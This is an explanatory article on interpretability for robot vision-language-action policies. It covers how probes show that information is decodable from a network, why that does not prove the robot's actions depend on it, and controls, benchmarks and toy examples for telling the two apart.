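# Information a Robot Policy Has and Information It Uses: Availability, Use and Effect in Diagnosing Embodied AI

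## Robot policies and three questions about what they know

A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. It takes in camera images, usually with a written instruction and the angles of the robot's joints, and puts out motor commands. Since 2023, a common way to build one has been to start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The result is called a vision-language-action (VLA) policy. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists several that complete more than 97% of the tasks on the most widely reported simulated benchmark. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one that cleans kitchens in homes that were not in its training data.

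A policy can also reach for the wrong object even when its network contains information about which object the instruction names. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took scenes in which a policy had learned to fetch one particular object and changed only the instruction, to name another object in plain view and within reach. When the instruction switched from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, for example, the robot still grasped the tomato sauce. Across four policies in simulation, the robot went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Yet in the two policies that the team examined internally, a simple classifier could identify the newly named object almost without error, using only the numbers the network had computed for the instruction's words.

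This raises three separate questions. The first, availability, is whether the information is in the network at all. The second, use, is whether the action depends on it, so that different content inside the network would produce different motor commands. The third, effect, is whether that difference changes what happens in the world, such as which object ends up in the gripper or how hard the fingers press. For the BBQ sauce, the information is available. The question of use is harder to answer, because motor commands can shift a little under a new instruction without sending the gripper towards the new bottle.

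Research on language models drew this distinction earlier. Jiang and colleagues cite John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) and Yonatan Belinkov (2022), who separated what a probe (a small model trained to read a variable out of a network's activity) can decode from what the network itself uses. Robotics papers took up the distinction in 2025 and 2026 and gave it several names. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Embodied Interpretability* that showing that information "exists" does not show that the model "uses" it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, call this the representation–utilization gap, and Jiang and colleagues call it a grounding gap. The two terms differ slightly in scope. Wang's team mostly asks whether the part of the network that produces actions draws on a piece of information, while Jiang's team traces the information's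 effect through to the object the robot picks up.

### Why a success rate does not answer them

The usual measure of a policy is its success rate, the share of attempts that end with the task done. The success rate does not answer any of the three questions, because policies that work quite differently inside can earn the same score. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that scores 97.1% on the standard benchmark, can do one group of tasks without using the instruction. In these tasks the robot has to pick out an object, and replacing the instruction with a blank hardly changed the success rate. When the researchers made a different object in the same scene the goal and named it in the instruction, the success rate fell nearly to zero.

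Low scores are just as hard to interpret. A robot that drops the bottle may have had the right target throughout but a poor grip. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that during failing runs, the activations of the policy π0.5 still carried enough information about task progress to build a failure alarm. So a failed run is weak evidence that the network lacked the relevant information.

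### From images and words to motor commands

π0, the 2024 predecessor of π0.5, is a convenient policy to walk through, since many later ones share its general plan. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe it, each cycle starts with two or three camera images, an instruction and a list of joint angles. An image encoder converts each picture into a row of vectors, and the words of the instruction become vectors of the same length. These vectors are called tokens. The joint angles enter as a token too.

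The tokens then pass through a stack of 18 layers. In each layer a token collects information from other tokens, in proportions that the network computes afresh every time (this step is called attention), and a further computation transforms what it has collected. Each layer adds its result to what came in. In the simplified notation of Bhardwaj and colleagues, where $z^i$ stands for the vectors entering layer $i$ and $f^i$ for what that layer computes,

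$$z^{i+1} = z^i + f^i(z^i).$$

The vectors $z^i$ are the activations. A claim that some fact is "in" a policy therefore needs an address: which layer, and which tokens.

π0 sends the image and instruction tokens through the weights of the vision-language model, which has about 3 billion parameters. The joint angles and the actions go through a second, smaller set of about 300 million, the action expert. The two sets of weights meet only in attention, and the traffic is one-way: action tokens can draw on image and instruction tokens, but not the reverse. This matters a good deal for what follows. Whatever the action expert gets from the instruction has to arrive through attention, so the name of an object can sit in the instruction's activations, perfectly legible to a probe, while the action tokens take little from it.

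The output is a chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the network produces all at once. For π0, a chunk has 50 actions. Robots that take 20 commands a second carry out 16 actions from the chunk before the policy computes a new one, and robots that take 50 a second carry out 25, so the policy receives a new observation of the scene every 0.8 or 0.5 seconds.

To produce a chunk, π0 uses flow matching, a variant of the diffusion methods familiar from image generators. It begins with random numbers in place of the 50 actions and nudges them towards a plausible movement in ten steps:

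$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \delta = 0.1.$$

Here $A^0$ is pure noise, $A^1$ is the finished chunk, $o$ is everything the policy has observed (including the instruction), and $v_\theta$ is the direction the network predicts at each step. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) gives the matching training rule for two later policies. The rule blends a human demonstration with noise and trains the network to predict the demonstration minus the noise, which is the direction from the noise to the demonstration. Sampling is useful because a task often has several good solutions. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but if it averaged the two paths it would hit the obstacle.

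The policy produces a somewhat different chunk each time, even from the same images and words, because the starting noise differs. This makes the policy harder to study, since a change in action after a change in instruction may come from the noise alone. The researcher has to start both runs from the same noise or check that the change is larger than the one fresh noise causes.

Four policies come up again and again in this literature:

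- π0.5 (2025) adds an intermediate step to π0's design. It first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes the actions from the subtask and the current observation.
- GR00T is Nvidia's line of policies for humanoid robots. The first release, which *GR00T N1* (2025) documents, has 2.2 billion parameters and passes the outputs of its vision-language model to a separate action module. In the later N1.7, Wulff and Cangelosi note, that module attends to the instruction's tokens only in some of its layers.
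- OpenVLA (2024) is an open 7-billion-parameter policy. It cuts each dimension of movement into bins and outputs the bins as if they were words, with no flow matching involved.
- Octo (2024) is a much smaller open policy, with 93 million parameters and diffusion sampling.

Kadam and Parsa give the figures for OpenVLA and Octo, which learned from 970,000 and 800,000 recorded robot episodes respectively.

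### World-action models

A second family of policies usually starts from a model that generates video. Kadam and Parsa put the difference in terms of what the network learns to predict. A VLA policy learns a distribution over the action chunk $A_t$ given the current observation. A world-action model (WAM) learns a joint distribution over the next $k$ frames and the actions,

$$p(O_{t+1:t+k},\, A_t \mid o_t, \ell_t),$$

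where $O_{t+1:t+k}$ are future images, or compressed versions of them, and $\ell_t$ is the instruction. The hope is that a network which can predict how a drawer slides will be better at pulling one.

Wang and colleagues sort designs into three groups by how they use the prediction at run time. Some generate the future frames first and then work out the actions that would lead there. Others keep the predicted future in compressed form inside the network. A third group, which includes Fast-WAM, learns to predict the future during training but skips that step at run time to save computation, on the expectation that the shared activations still reflect what was learned. The term WAM has no settled definition. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) requires action generation to be coupled to prediction at run time, although the coupling can be as loose as "auxiliary". A definition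 based on training would clearly cover all three groups.

### Imitation, and why the instruction can become redundant

Most of these policies learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to what they did. As a formula, in the version that Black and colleagues give for VLA policies in general, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

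$$\mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\, o_t,\, \ell)\sim \mathcal{D}}\; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell),$$

that is, the average log-probability of the demonstrated chunk $a_{t:t+H}$, given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$, over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Nothing in this expression rewards the policy for following the instruction as such. It rewards matching the demonstrator, by whatever route.

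That becomes a problem when every scene in the data comes with a single task. If the table with the tomato sauce always means "fetch the tomato sauce", the picture alone predicts the demonstration, and the words add nothing. *LangForce* (2026) makes this exact. Write $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. The information that the instruction and the action share, once the image is known, has a ceiling:

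$$I(a; \ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

$H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, so it is the most information that the action can add about the instruction. It is zero for ten tasks in ten distinct scenes, because the image already identifies the task. If ten equally common tasks share one identical scene, it is $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits, and the policy cannot match the demonstrators without the instruction. Even then, the limit falls as the episode goes on, since the task can be inferred from a frame that shows the arm halfway to the drawer.

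*LangForce* concludes that such data prevents a model from learning any dependence on language beyond what the image supplies. That seems a little too strong, because the bound limits only what the demonstrations can teach, and a network that began as a vision-language model may still react to words. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on tasks where the scene reveals the target, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on tasks that share one scene. The smaller drop on the first set of tasks is consistent with the bound, but it is far from zero. The results of the blank-instruction test fit the bound less well, since Fei and colleagues reported a significant drop only for long multi-step tasks, and not for the tasks that share a scene.

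### Open loop and closed loop

There are two ways to run a policy for study. In open loop, the researcher feeds it recorded observations and records the actions it produces, but no robot carries them out. Wulff and Cangelosi did this with 10,000 moments drawn from recorded demonstrations. The method takes few resources and lets researchers test both versions of an instruction on exactly the same image. Zhang and colleagues scored actions along recorded expert trajectories to keep comparisons controlled in this way, because otherwise the runs diverge and accumulating errors mix with the effect of the change under study.

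In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated robot carries out the policy's actions, and the policy then receives the resulting scene. The policy may correct a deviation of a few millimetres at its next observation, or the deviation may tip over a bottle and spoil the rest of the run. Open-loop tests can show that an action depends on something, but only closed-loop tests can show whether that dependence matters to the task. The tomato sauce result came from a closed-loop test.

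Black and colleagues also use "open-loop" for a robot that works through part of a chunk before it looks again. In the sense above, that robot is running in closed loop, because it moves and sees the consequences about half a second later.

### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

Much of the evidence comes from one simulated benchmark. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built 130 tasks for a robot arm, each with 50 human demonstrations, in order to study how robots learn one task after another. Papers on VLA policies mostly report four groups of ten tasks:

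- Spatial: put a bowl on a plate, where two identical bowls differ only in where they stand.
- Object: pick up and place an object, a different one for each task.
- Goal: the same objects in the same places throughout, with ten different things to do.
- Long: tasks with several steps.

How much a result reveals about language depends on the design. Only the Goal group keeps the starting scene fixed while the task varies, so the words should matter most there. In the original paper, policies did no better with embeddings of full task descriptions than with embeddings of bare task identifiers, which suggests that the descriptions served as little more than labels.

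Scores on LIBERO are now so close to the maximum that they distinguish policies poorly. Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus to make the same tasks harder in controlled ways. They vary the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. *DIVA* (2026) counts 10,030 variants, and the standard protocol excludes all of them from training. π0 scored 94.2% on the original tasks, 15.8% with the camera moved and 6.6% with a different starting pose. Newer policies handle these changes better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports one that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus.

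The 1,537 language variants in LIBERO-Plus reword the instruction but keep the task the same, so the rewording does not hurt a policy that ignores the instruction. The policy in *RoboSeed* scored 83.86% on these variants, which is equally compatible with a robust grasp of paraphrase and with no attention to the instruction. Telling the two apart requires instructions that ask for something the scene does not already suggest.

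## Availability: what a decoding probe shows

A variable is available in a policy if a decoder can recover it from the policy's activations better than suitable controls allow. A claim of availability has to name the variable (such as which bottle the instruction asks for), the place in the network (layer 12, at the instruction's tokens), the family of decoders (linear classifiers) and the data. Changing any of these can change the result. A small neural network may recover something that a linear classifier misses. If the tomato sauce always stands on the left in the recorded scenes, we can't tell from those scenes whether a decoder recovers "tomato sauce" or "left".

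### Fitting a linear probe

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, give an early example in robotics. They wanted to supply a symbolic reasoning program with facts such as "the bowl is on the plate", taken directly from OpenVLA's activations. They went about it in four steps:

1. Record. They ran OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO Spatial tasks until they had five successful episodes of each. At every time step they saved a vector of 4,096 numbers from each of 33 places, namely the embedding layer and the 32 layers above it.
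2. Label. Detector functions in the simulator determined which of 224 statements about objects were true at that moment, and which of 12 statements about the action (for example, that the robot has grasped the bowl). The team dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames.
3. Fit. For each layer's vector $h$, the probe computes $\hat{y} = \sigma(Wh + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes each output into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the true labels probable. OpenVLA's own weights do not change.
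4. Test. The team measured accuracy on episodes that the probe had not seen. Each episode went entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

Accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers for both objects and actions, but clearly lower in the embedding layer. Facts about objects did not appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, although the team had expected them to.

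This is fairly weak evidence that OpenVLA keeps track of the scene. Apart from two black bowls, every object in these tasks starts in the same place, and the robot always carries a black bowl to the plate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made probing much easier. The accuracy figure can also mislead, because the filter keeps even a statement that is true in only 2% of frames, and a probe that always answers "false" is right about that statement 98% of the time. The held-out episodes came from the same ten tasks as the training episodes, so a probe that recognised which task was running, and roughly how far along it was, could infer most of the statements without more specific information. The study had no shuffled-label, untrained-network or raw-input control to test for such shortcuts.

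### Amount of information and ease of access

There is a limit to what any probe can find. A policy computes its activations $Z$ from its input $X$, and the input depends on the state of the world, including the variable of interest $Y$. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(Y; Z) \le I(Y; X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. No layer can hold more information about where the bottle stands than the camera images, instruction and joint angles hold together. The random noise from which π0 starts its actions does not alter this, since the noise is unrelated to the world.

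Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, concluded that the activations of BERT, a language model, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the input sentence itself. This holds if no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is a mild assumption. By this measure, a probe cannot find anything in the network that was not already in the text. They suggested that probing might not be well-grounded, and that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

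Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. Their motivating example is an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader without the key and without vast computing power can do nothing with it. So they restrict the decoder to a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ and ask how well the best member of that family can do:

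$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[z](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

Here $f[z](y)$ is the probability that decoder $f$ assigns to the true value $y$ given the activations $z$, and $\varnothing$ means that the decoder gets no input and must rely on base rates. The difference is the usable information, or V-information. Suppose the instruction names each of two bottles equally often. Without the activations, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best linear decoder has an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activations hold 0.8 bits that a linear decoder can use. Fitting a probe and measuring its loss on new data estimates this quantity.

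If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family of functions, computation can increase V-information. A policy's middle layer can therefore hold more linearly usable information about the bottle's position than the camera image does, even though it cannot hold more information in total. V-information is also easier to estimate from a limited sample than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries. For linear regression, V-information is proportional to $R^2$, the share of variance that a prediction explains.

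A successful probe shows that a certain kind of decoder can extract the information. The policy's action layers are a different decoder, which is one reason the policy may leave decodable information unused.

### Controls and the errors they catch

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the recorded activations and fit the probe again. The resulting score is the baseline for judging the real probe. For the statement that is true in 2% of frames, the baseline is an accuracy of 98%, not 50%. Test examples that slipped into the training data can also raise it. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) used this control on language models that read engineering sketches as text. The probes had to identify which of eight relations, such as parallel or tangent, held between two elements of a sketch. The best layers scored between 0.678 and 0.720 on a scale from 0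 to 1 that gives each relation equal weight. In the paper's figures, the shuffled-label probes scored about 0.12, which is the level of guessing. But shuffling destroys every link between activations and labels at once, so it cannot show which link the real probe used.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares a probe's accuracy on a real task, labelling each word's part of speech, with its accuracy on a control task. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on this only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's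 high control score shows that it could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% and barely changed the real-task score.

For a robot policy, the natural counterpart of the word is the scene, so a researcher could give each table layout a random label and measure how well the probe learns it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a state's position alone partly predicts the label. One of the paper's controls similarly gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position exactly as informative as before.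 The real probes' AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher than this second control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. The second control would transfer well to robotics, where a researcher could shuffle the label "the robot has grasped the bowl" among frames from the same scene and the same stage of the task.

High selectivity is not enough to show that a robot policy's activations encode the property itself, though the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it that way. A probe for whether the robot is holding the bowl can beat a scene control just by tracking how much of the episode has passed, because the robot nearly always holds the bowl halfway through and never at the start.

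Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because they see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds structure in the activations. They recommend the most accurate probe available, whatever its size, because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. They are right if the goal is to estimate mutual information, but that is usually not the goal when diagnosing a policy, because a powerful enough decoder could recover most visible facts from the camera image alone. A linear probe tests whether the network has put the fact into a simple form. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of decoder family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes something, which seems the most sensible way to settle the dispute.

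Researchers can fit the same probe to an untrained network, which has the same design but random weights. This helps them avoid a different mistake, crediting training with information that the architecture passes along anyway. Liang and colleagues also used probes to predict whether a whole sketch had too few constraints, too many or just enough. Trained models scored 0.718 to 0.739, but untrained ones already reached 0.676 to 0.690. For the relation between two elements, training raised the score by much more, between 0.174 and 0.220. The information is available in both cases, but only in the second is there much reason to say that training made it decodable by a linear probe. For a VLA policy, it is also useful to compare against the original vision-language model, because this can show what robot training added or removed.

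The raw-input baseline applies the same family of decoders directly to the input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) includes this baseline in its definition, under which a network has learned a representation only if no equally simple function can read it off the input. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents the robot's position on a floor plan. If the input already contained the coordinates, decoding the position from a layer would not show that the network had learned to represent it. Decoding an elbow angle from π0 would not show this either, because π0 receives its joint angles as input.

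In the sketch experiments, a linear classifier on the raw input numbers scored only 0.372 at naming the relation between two elements. Gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, scored about 0.70 on the same numbers, and so did a linear probe on the trained model's activations. The input therefore already contained the information, and the model made it accessible to a linear decoder.

Lastly, the test scenes must be new, and the label must not be predictable from the scene alone. Splitting the data by scene rather than by frame meets the first condition, but the second depends on which scenes the researcher collects. If each table comes with a single task, a probe can predict the requested object from the table, even when it reads image tokens that contain nothing from the instruction. New scenes do not solve this if, for example, the requested bottle always stands nearest the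 robot. The data must include the same scene with different instructions and the same instruction in different scenes. The Goal tasks in LIBERO meet the first of these requirements because they all share one scene.

### Incremental availability

Researchers often want to know what a layer adds to another source of information, such as the current frame. Incremental availability is what a decoder can recover about a variable from the layer beyond what that other source already provides. For example, a probe may decode from a layer that a drawer was open two seconds ago, but if the drawer is still open, the current frame also indicates this. Research on whether policies retain past frames depends on distinguishing incremental availability from availability alone.

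Subtracting the frame probe's score from the layer probe's score does not measure what the layer adds to the current frame. Suppose that in 90% of moments the frame shows whether the robot has already pressed a button, and the layer encodes the answer only for the remaining 10%. The layer probe scores far lower than the frame probe, so the subtraction gives a negative number, even though the frame and the layer together give the answer in every case.

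Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline $B$ together with the activations $Z$. The other receives $B$ with zeros in place of the activations. The difference in their performance estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, Z).$$

Pimentel and colleagues prove that, with mutual information, plain subtraction is enough whenever the baseline $B$ is a function of the activations $Z$. The proof does not apply to a restricted decoder, because information that is easy to decode from $B$ may be hard to decode from $Z$.

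The choice of method can change a finding. In RoBERTa, another language model, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. The conditional method showed that only the portion already present in the word embeddings decays, while information derived from context persists into much deeper layers. In a robotics study, subtraction could likewise suggest that a policy loses information when it has only stopped duplicating what is in the camera image.

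### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

Suppose a layer holds two numbers, one for the side where the tomato sauce stands and one for the side the instruction names. Each is $+1$ for left and $-1$ for right, and all four combinations are equally common. The instruction refers to the tomato sauce exactly when the two numbers match. Together they determine the answer completely, so their mutual information with the answer is 1 bit. But the best linear probe of the form above assigns a probability of one half every time, so the linearly usable information is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information.

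The mathematics of probing is also one-sided. For any probe $q$ with expected loss $H_q(Y \mid Z)$,

$$I(Y; Z) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid Z).$$

A better probe can raise this lower bound, so a low bound doesn't show that there is little information. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong layer, averaged over tokens that should have stayed separate, or collected too few examples. A negative result supports at most a statement such as "no linear decoder recovered this variable from this layer on these scenes". It is more convincing if flexible decoders also fail, and if the same procedure recovers a comparable variable from the same place.

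### Answers that fade towards the action layers

Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, used probes to find out what happens to everyday knowledge when a vision-language model becomes a robot policy. In their simulated test, two images lie on a table and the robot has to put a cube on the one that matches the instruction, such as the image of the person who is smiling more. The test has 1,720 questions in 12 categories. Each question runs twice, with the images swapped, so that always choosing the left side gives no advantage.

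Most policies scored well on colour but close to chance on nearly everything else. π0 was right 86% of the time on colour and 51% on emotion, and OpenVLA was right 89% of the time on colour and 48% on emotion. Magma, which was trained on vision-language and robot data together, was the clear exception, with 72% on emotion and 94% on recognising celebrities.

The team then fitted a linear probe to every layer for four of the harder categories: attributes, states, emotions and counting. The probe had to predict which side held the correct answer, whichever side the robot chose. Accuracy was often above chance in the middle layers of the vision-language part and declined towards the layers that produce actions. To compare policies, the team calculated retention, the best above-chance accuracy in the action part divided by the best above-chance accuracy in the vision-language part:

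$$\text{retention} \approx \frac{\max_n s_n^{\text{action}} - c}{\max_n s_n^{\text{vision-language}} - c},$$

where $s_n$ is the accuracy at layer $n$ and $c$ is chance, here 50%. The averages over categories were:

| Policy | Best layer, vision-language part | Best layer, action part | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | 75.2% | 72.6% | 0.87 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | 68.0% | 65.0% | 0.82 |
| SpatialVLA | 65.7% | 62.6% | 0.78 |
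| OpenVLA | 68.7% | 64.6% | 0.77 |
| SmolVLA | 63.2% | 57.7% | 0.58 |
| π0 | 65.0% | 55.4% | 0.36 |

The middle-layer peak is the more informative half of this result because it shows that the right answer is partly available inside a policy that responds more or less at random. OpenVLA scored between 48% and 51% in these four categories when it had to act, but a probe on its best layer averaged 68.7%.

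The decline is harder to interpret. If a robot picks the correct image only half the time, its choice is unrelated to the correct answer. The layers closest to the output need only carry that choice, so a probe for the correct answer should weaken there whatever the cause. The action layers may also hold the answer in a form that a linear probe misses. Each percentage in the table is the best of many probes, which biases it upwards. For π0, where the team fitted separate probes for each sampling step of the action expert, that selection could account for much of the five points above chance.

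Asking a model questions in text is not a reliable substitute for probing it. Kachaev and colleagues also asked vision-language models the questions as text, and in most categories the original models scored roughly 20 to 40 points above the policies built from them. But PaliGemma, which π0 is built on, scored only 47% on colour in text, while π0 put the cube on the right colour 86% of the time. PaliGemma's low text score therefore can't mean that the colour information was missing.

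### Probing for the present and for the future

The probes so far decode something about the present moment. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that this leaves out much of what matters to a robot, such as how high a mug will be after the next movement. That depends on the movement, so they give the probe a candidate action chunk $u$ as well as the activations:

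$$\psi(F_u(x)) \approx \langle \lambda(x), \gamma_\psi(u) \rangle.$$

Here $x$ is the physical state, $F_u(x)$ is the state after the robot carries out the chunk $u$, and $\psi$ is the quantity of interest, such as the mug's height. The activations are $\lambda(x)$, and $\gamma_\psi(u)$ is the probe's weights on them. A static probe uses the same weights for every chunk. In an action-conditioned probe, the weights depend on the chunk, but the prediction is still linear in the activations.

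They tested this on OpenVLA-OFT, in a LIBERO task where the robot puts two mugs on two plates. At each of 404 moments, they reset the simulator and ran 32 chunks of eight actions, which were the policy's own chunk and 31 smooth variations on it. The probe received each chunk as a short list of integrals that summarise the movement and the order of its parts. On held-out episodes, a static probe decoded the current heights of the two mugs with an $R^2$ of about 0.96. When they used the same values to predict the heights after the chunk, $R^2$ fell to 0.64 and 0.62. Adding a term for the effect of the chunk raised it to 0.95 and 0.96.

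That comparison makes the action term look more important than it is, because the static forecast is that the mugs don't move. Jeong and colleagues also predicted the change in height from the activations alone, without information about which chunk the robot ran, and reached an $R^2$ of 0.92 for both mugs. The activations determine the policy's own chunk, and all 32 chunks resemble it. Adding the actual chunk raised $R^2$ by only another 0.03 to 0.04.

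Predicting the change itself gives better evidence. For one horizontal coordinate of the second mug, $R^2$ was 0.66 without the chunk, 0.80 when a chunk's effect was fixed across situations, and 0.90 when the effect could vary with the activations. Neural-network decoders improved on the linear form by at most about 0.03. The activations therefore hold accessible information about how a given movement would turn out in a given situation.

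It is less clear that the policy itself predicts the consequences of its actions. If a layer encodes where the gripper and the mugs are, and whether the robot is holding one, a probe trained on simulated outcomes can learn the physics on its own. One test would be to train the same probe on the true positions from the simulator, then measure whether adding the policy's activations improves its predictions.

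## Use: why decodable information may leave the action unchanged

A policy uses a variable if changing the variable's encoded value, and nothing else, would change the policy's distribution over actions. To put this in a formula, let $z$ be the activations at a stated place in the network, where the variable $C$ has the encoded value $c$. Let $z_{c \to c'}$ be the same activations with another value, $c'$, in place of $c$ and all other content intact. Then

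$$U_C = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c'}\Big[\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, z),\; \pi(\cdot \mid x, z_{c \to c'})\big) \Big].$$

Here $x$ is the policy's input, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x, z)$ is the distribution over action chunks when the computation continues from $z$. $D$ is a distance between distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The average covers many situations and alternative values. If $U_C$ is zero, the policy does not use $C$ at that place in those situations. The policy might use colour at layer 5 but not at layer 12, or when the robot sorts blocks but not when it stacks them.

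A researcher can hold sampling noise fixed by starting the original and edited runs from the same random numbers. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) describes such a test on video-generating models. The researchers took only the random seeds that made a ball roll left, pushed the activations towards "right", and counted how many balls now rolled right. Because each seed stayed the same, any change in direction had to come from the edit to the activations.

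Paired runs can also exaggerate a change. Suppose the arm passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, depending on the noise, and an edit swaps the side for every noise sample. Every pair of chunks then differs, but the distribution of chunks is the same. To rule this out, the researcher has to compare the distribution of chunks with and without the edit.

Zhang and colleagues use a formula of the same form to score parts of a policy's input. They define the score by replacing one image or instruction token with an average token and adding up, over an episode, how far the action distribution moves. If the actions follow a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread $\sigma$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions is

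$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu - \tilde{\mu} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\tilde{\mu}$ are the mean actions before and after, so the squared difference between them is enough. But replacing a token removes everything it carries. A high score for the tokens that cover a bottle does not show whether its colour, shape or position affected the action.

### A tempting argument

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, note that a growing body of work had used probes to pinpoint the information that language models rely on. Applied to a robot policy, the reasoning would go roughly like this:

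1. A probe recovers the variable from the policy's activations.
2. Training keeps only information that lowers the training loss.
3. Information lowers the loss only by improving the actions.
4. Therefore the policy's actions depend on the variable.

A policy can contain information that makes no difference to its actions, mainly because nothing in the imitation objective removes it. The network may also have learned the information for another purpose, since most of these policies began as networks trained on a different objective, such as predicting text, and world-action models go on learning to predict images. A probe may also detect a correlate of the variable rather than the variable itself. Even if the probe did detect the variable, and training kept only information that lowered the loss by improving the actions, this would show only that the information helped somewhere in training,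 which may not include the scene where the robot is now failing.

### Three small policies

Suppose an activation holds a bottle's position $p$ and its colour $c$, where $c$ is $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. The action is a single number $a$, the distance the arm moves.

In the simplest case, $z = (p, c)$ and $a = 3p$. A probe can read the colour perfectly from the second coordinate. When $p = 2$, the arm moves 6, and changing the bottle's colour from red to blue doesn't alter that. Changing $p$ from 2 to 5 increases the movement to 15. So $U_C$ is zero even though the colour is fully available.

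The action can be independent of colour even when colour has no coordinate to itself. Suppose the activation is $z = (p + c,\; p - c)$ and the action is $a = 1.5z_1 + 1.5z_2$, which is again $3p$. Both coordinates now encode colour, and both affect the action. A red bottle at $p = 2$ gives $(3, 1)$ and a blue one gives $(1, 3)$, but the arm moves 6 both times because the two changes cancel. So finding units that encode a variable and also influence the action is not enough to show that the policy uses that variable.

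Correlation makes an unused variable look important. Let $p$ be $+1$ for right or $-1$ for left, keep $a = 3p$, and suppose that red bottles stand on the right 90% of the time and blue ones on the left 90% of the time. The average action is $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 2.4$ for red bottles and $-2.4$ for blue ones. Colour therefore predicts the arm's direction with 90% accuracy, but swapping the colour while keeping the position fixed leaves the action unchanged.

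The same correlation can invalidate a careless intervention. A common way to find a "colour direction" is to subtract the average activation for blue bottles from the average for red ones. With $z = (p, c)$, the averages are $(-0.8, -1)$ for blue and $(0.8, 1)$ for red, so the difference is $(1.6, 2)$. Adding this difference to the activation for a blue bottle changes the encoded colour to red, but it also shifts the encoded position by 1.6, which moves the arm by an extra 4.8. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the policy uses colour.

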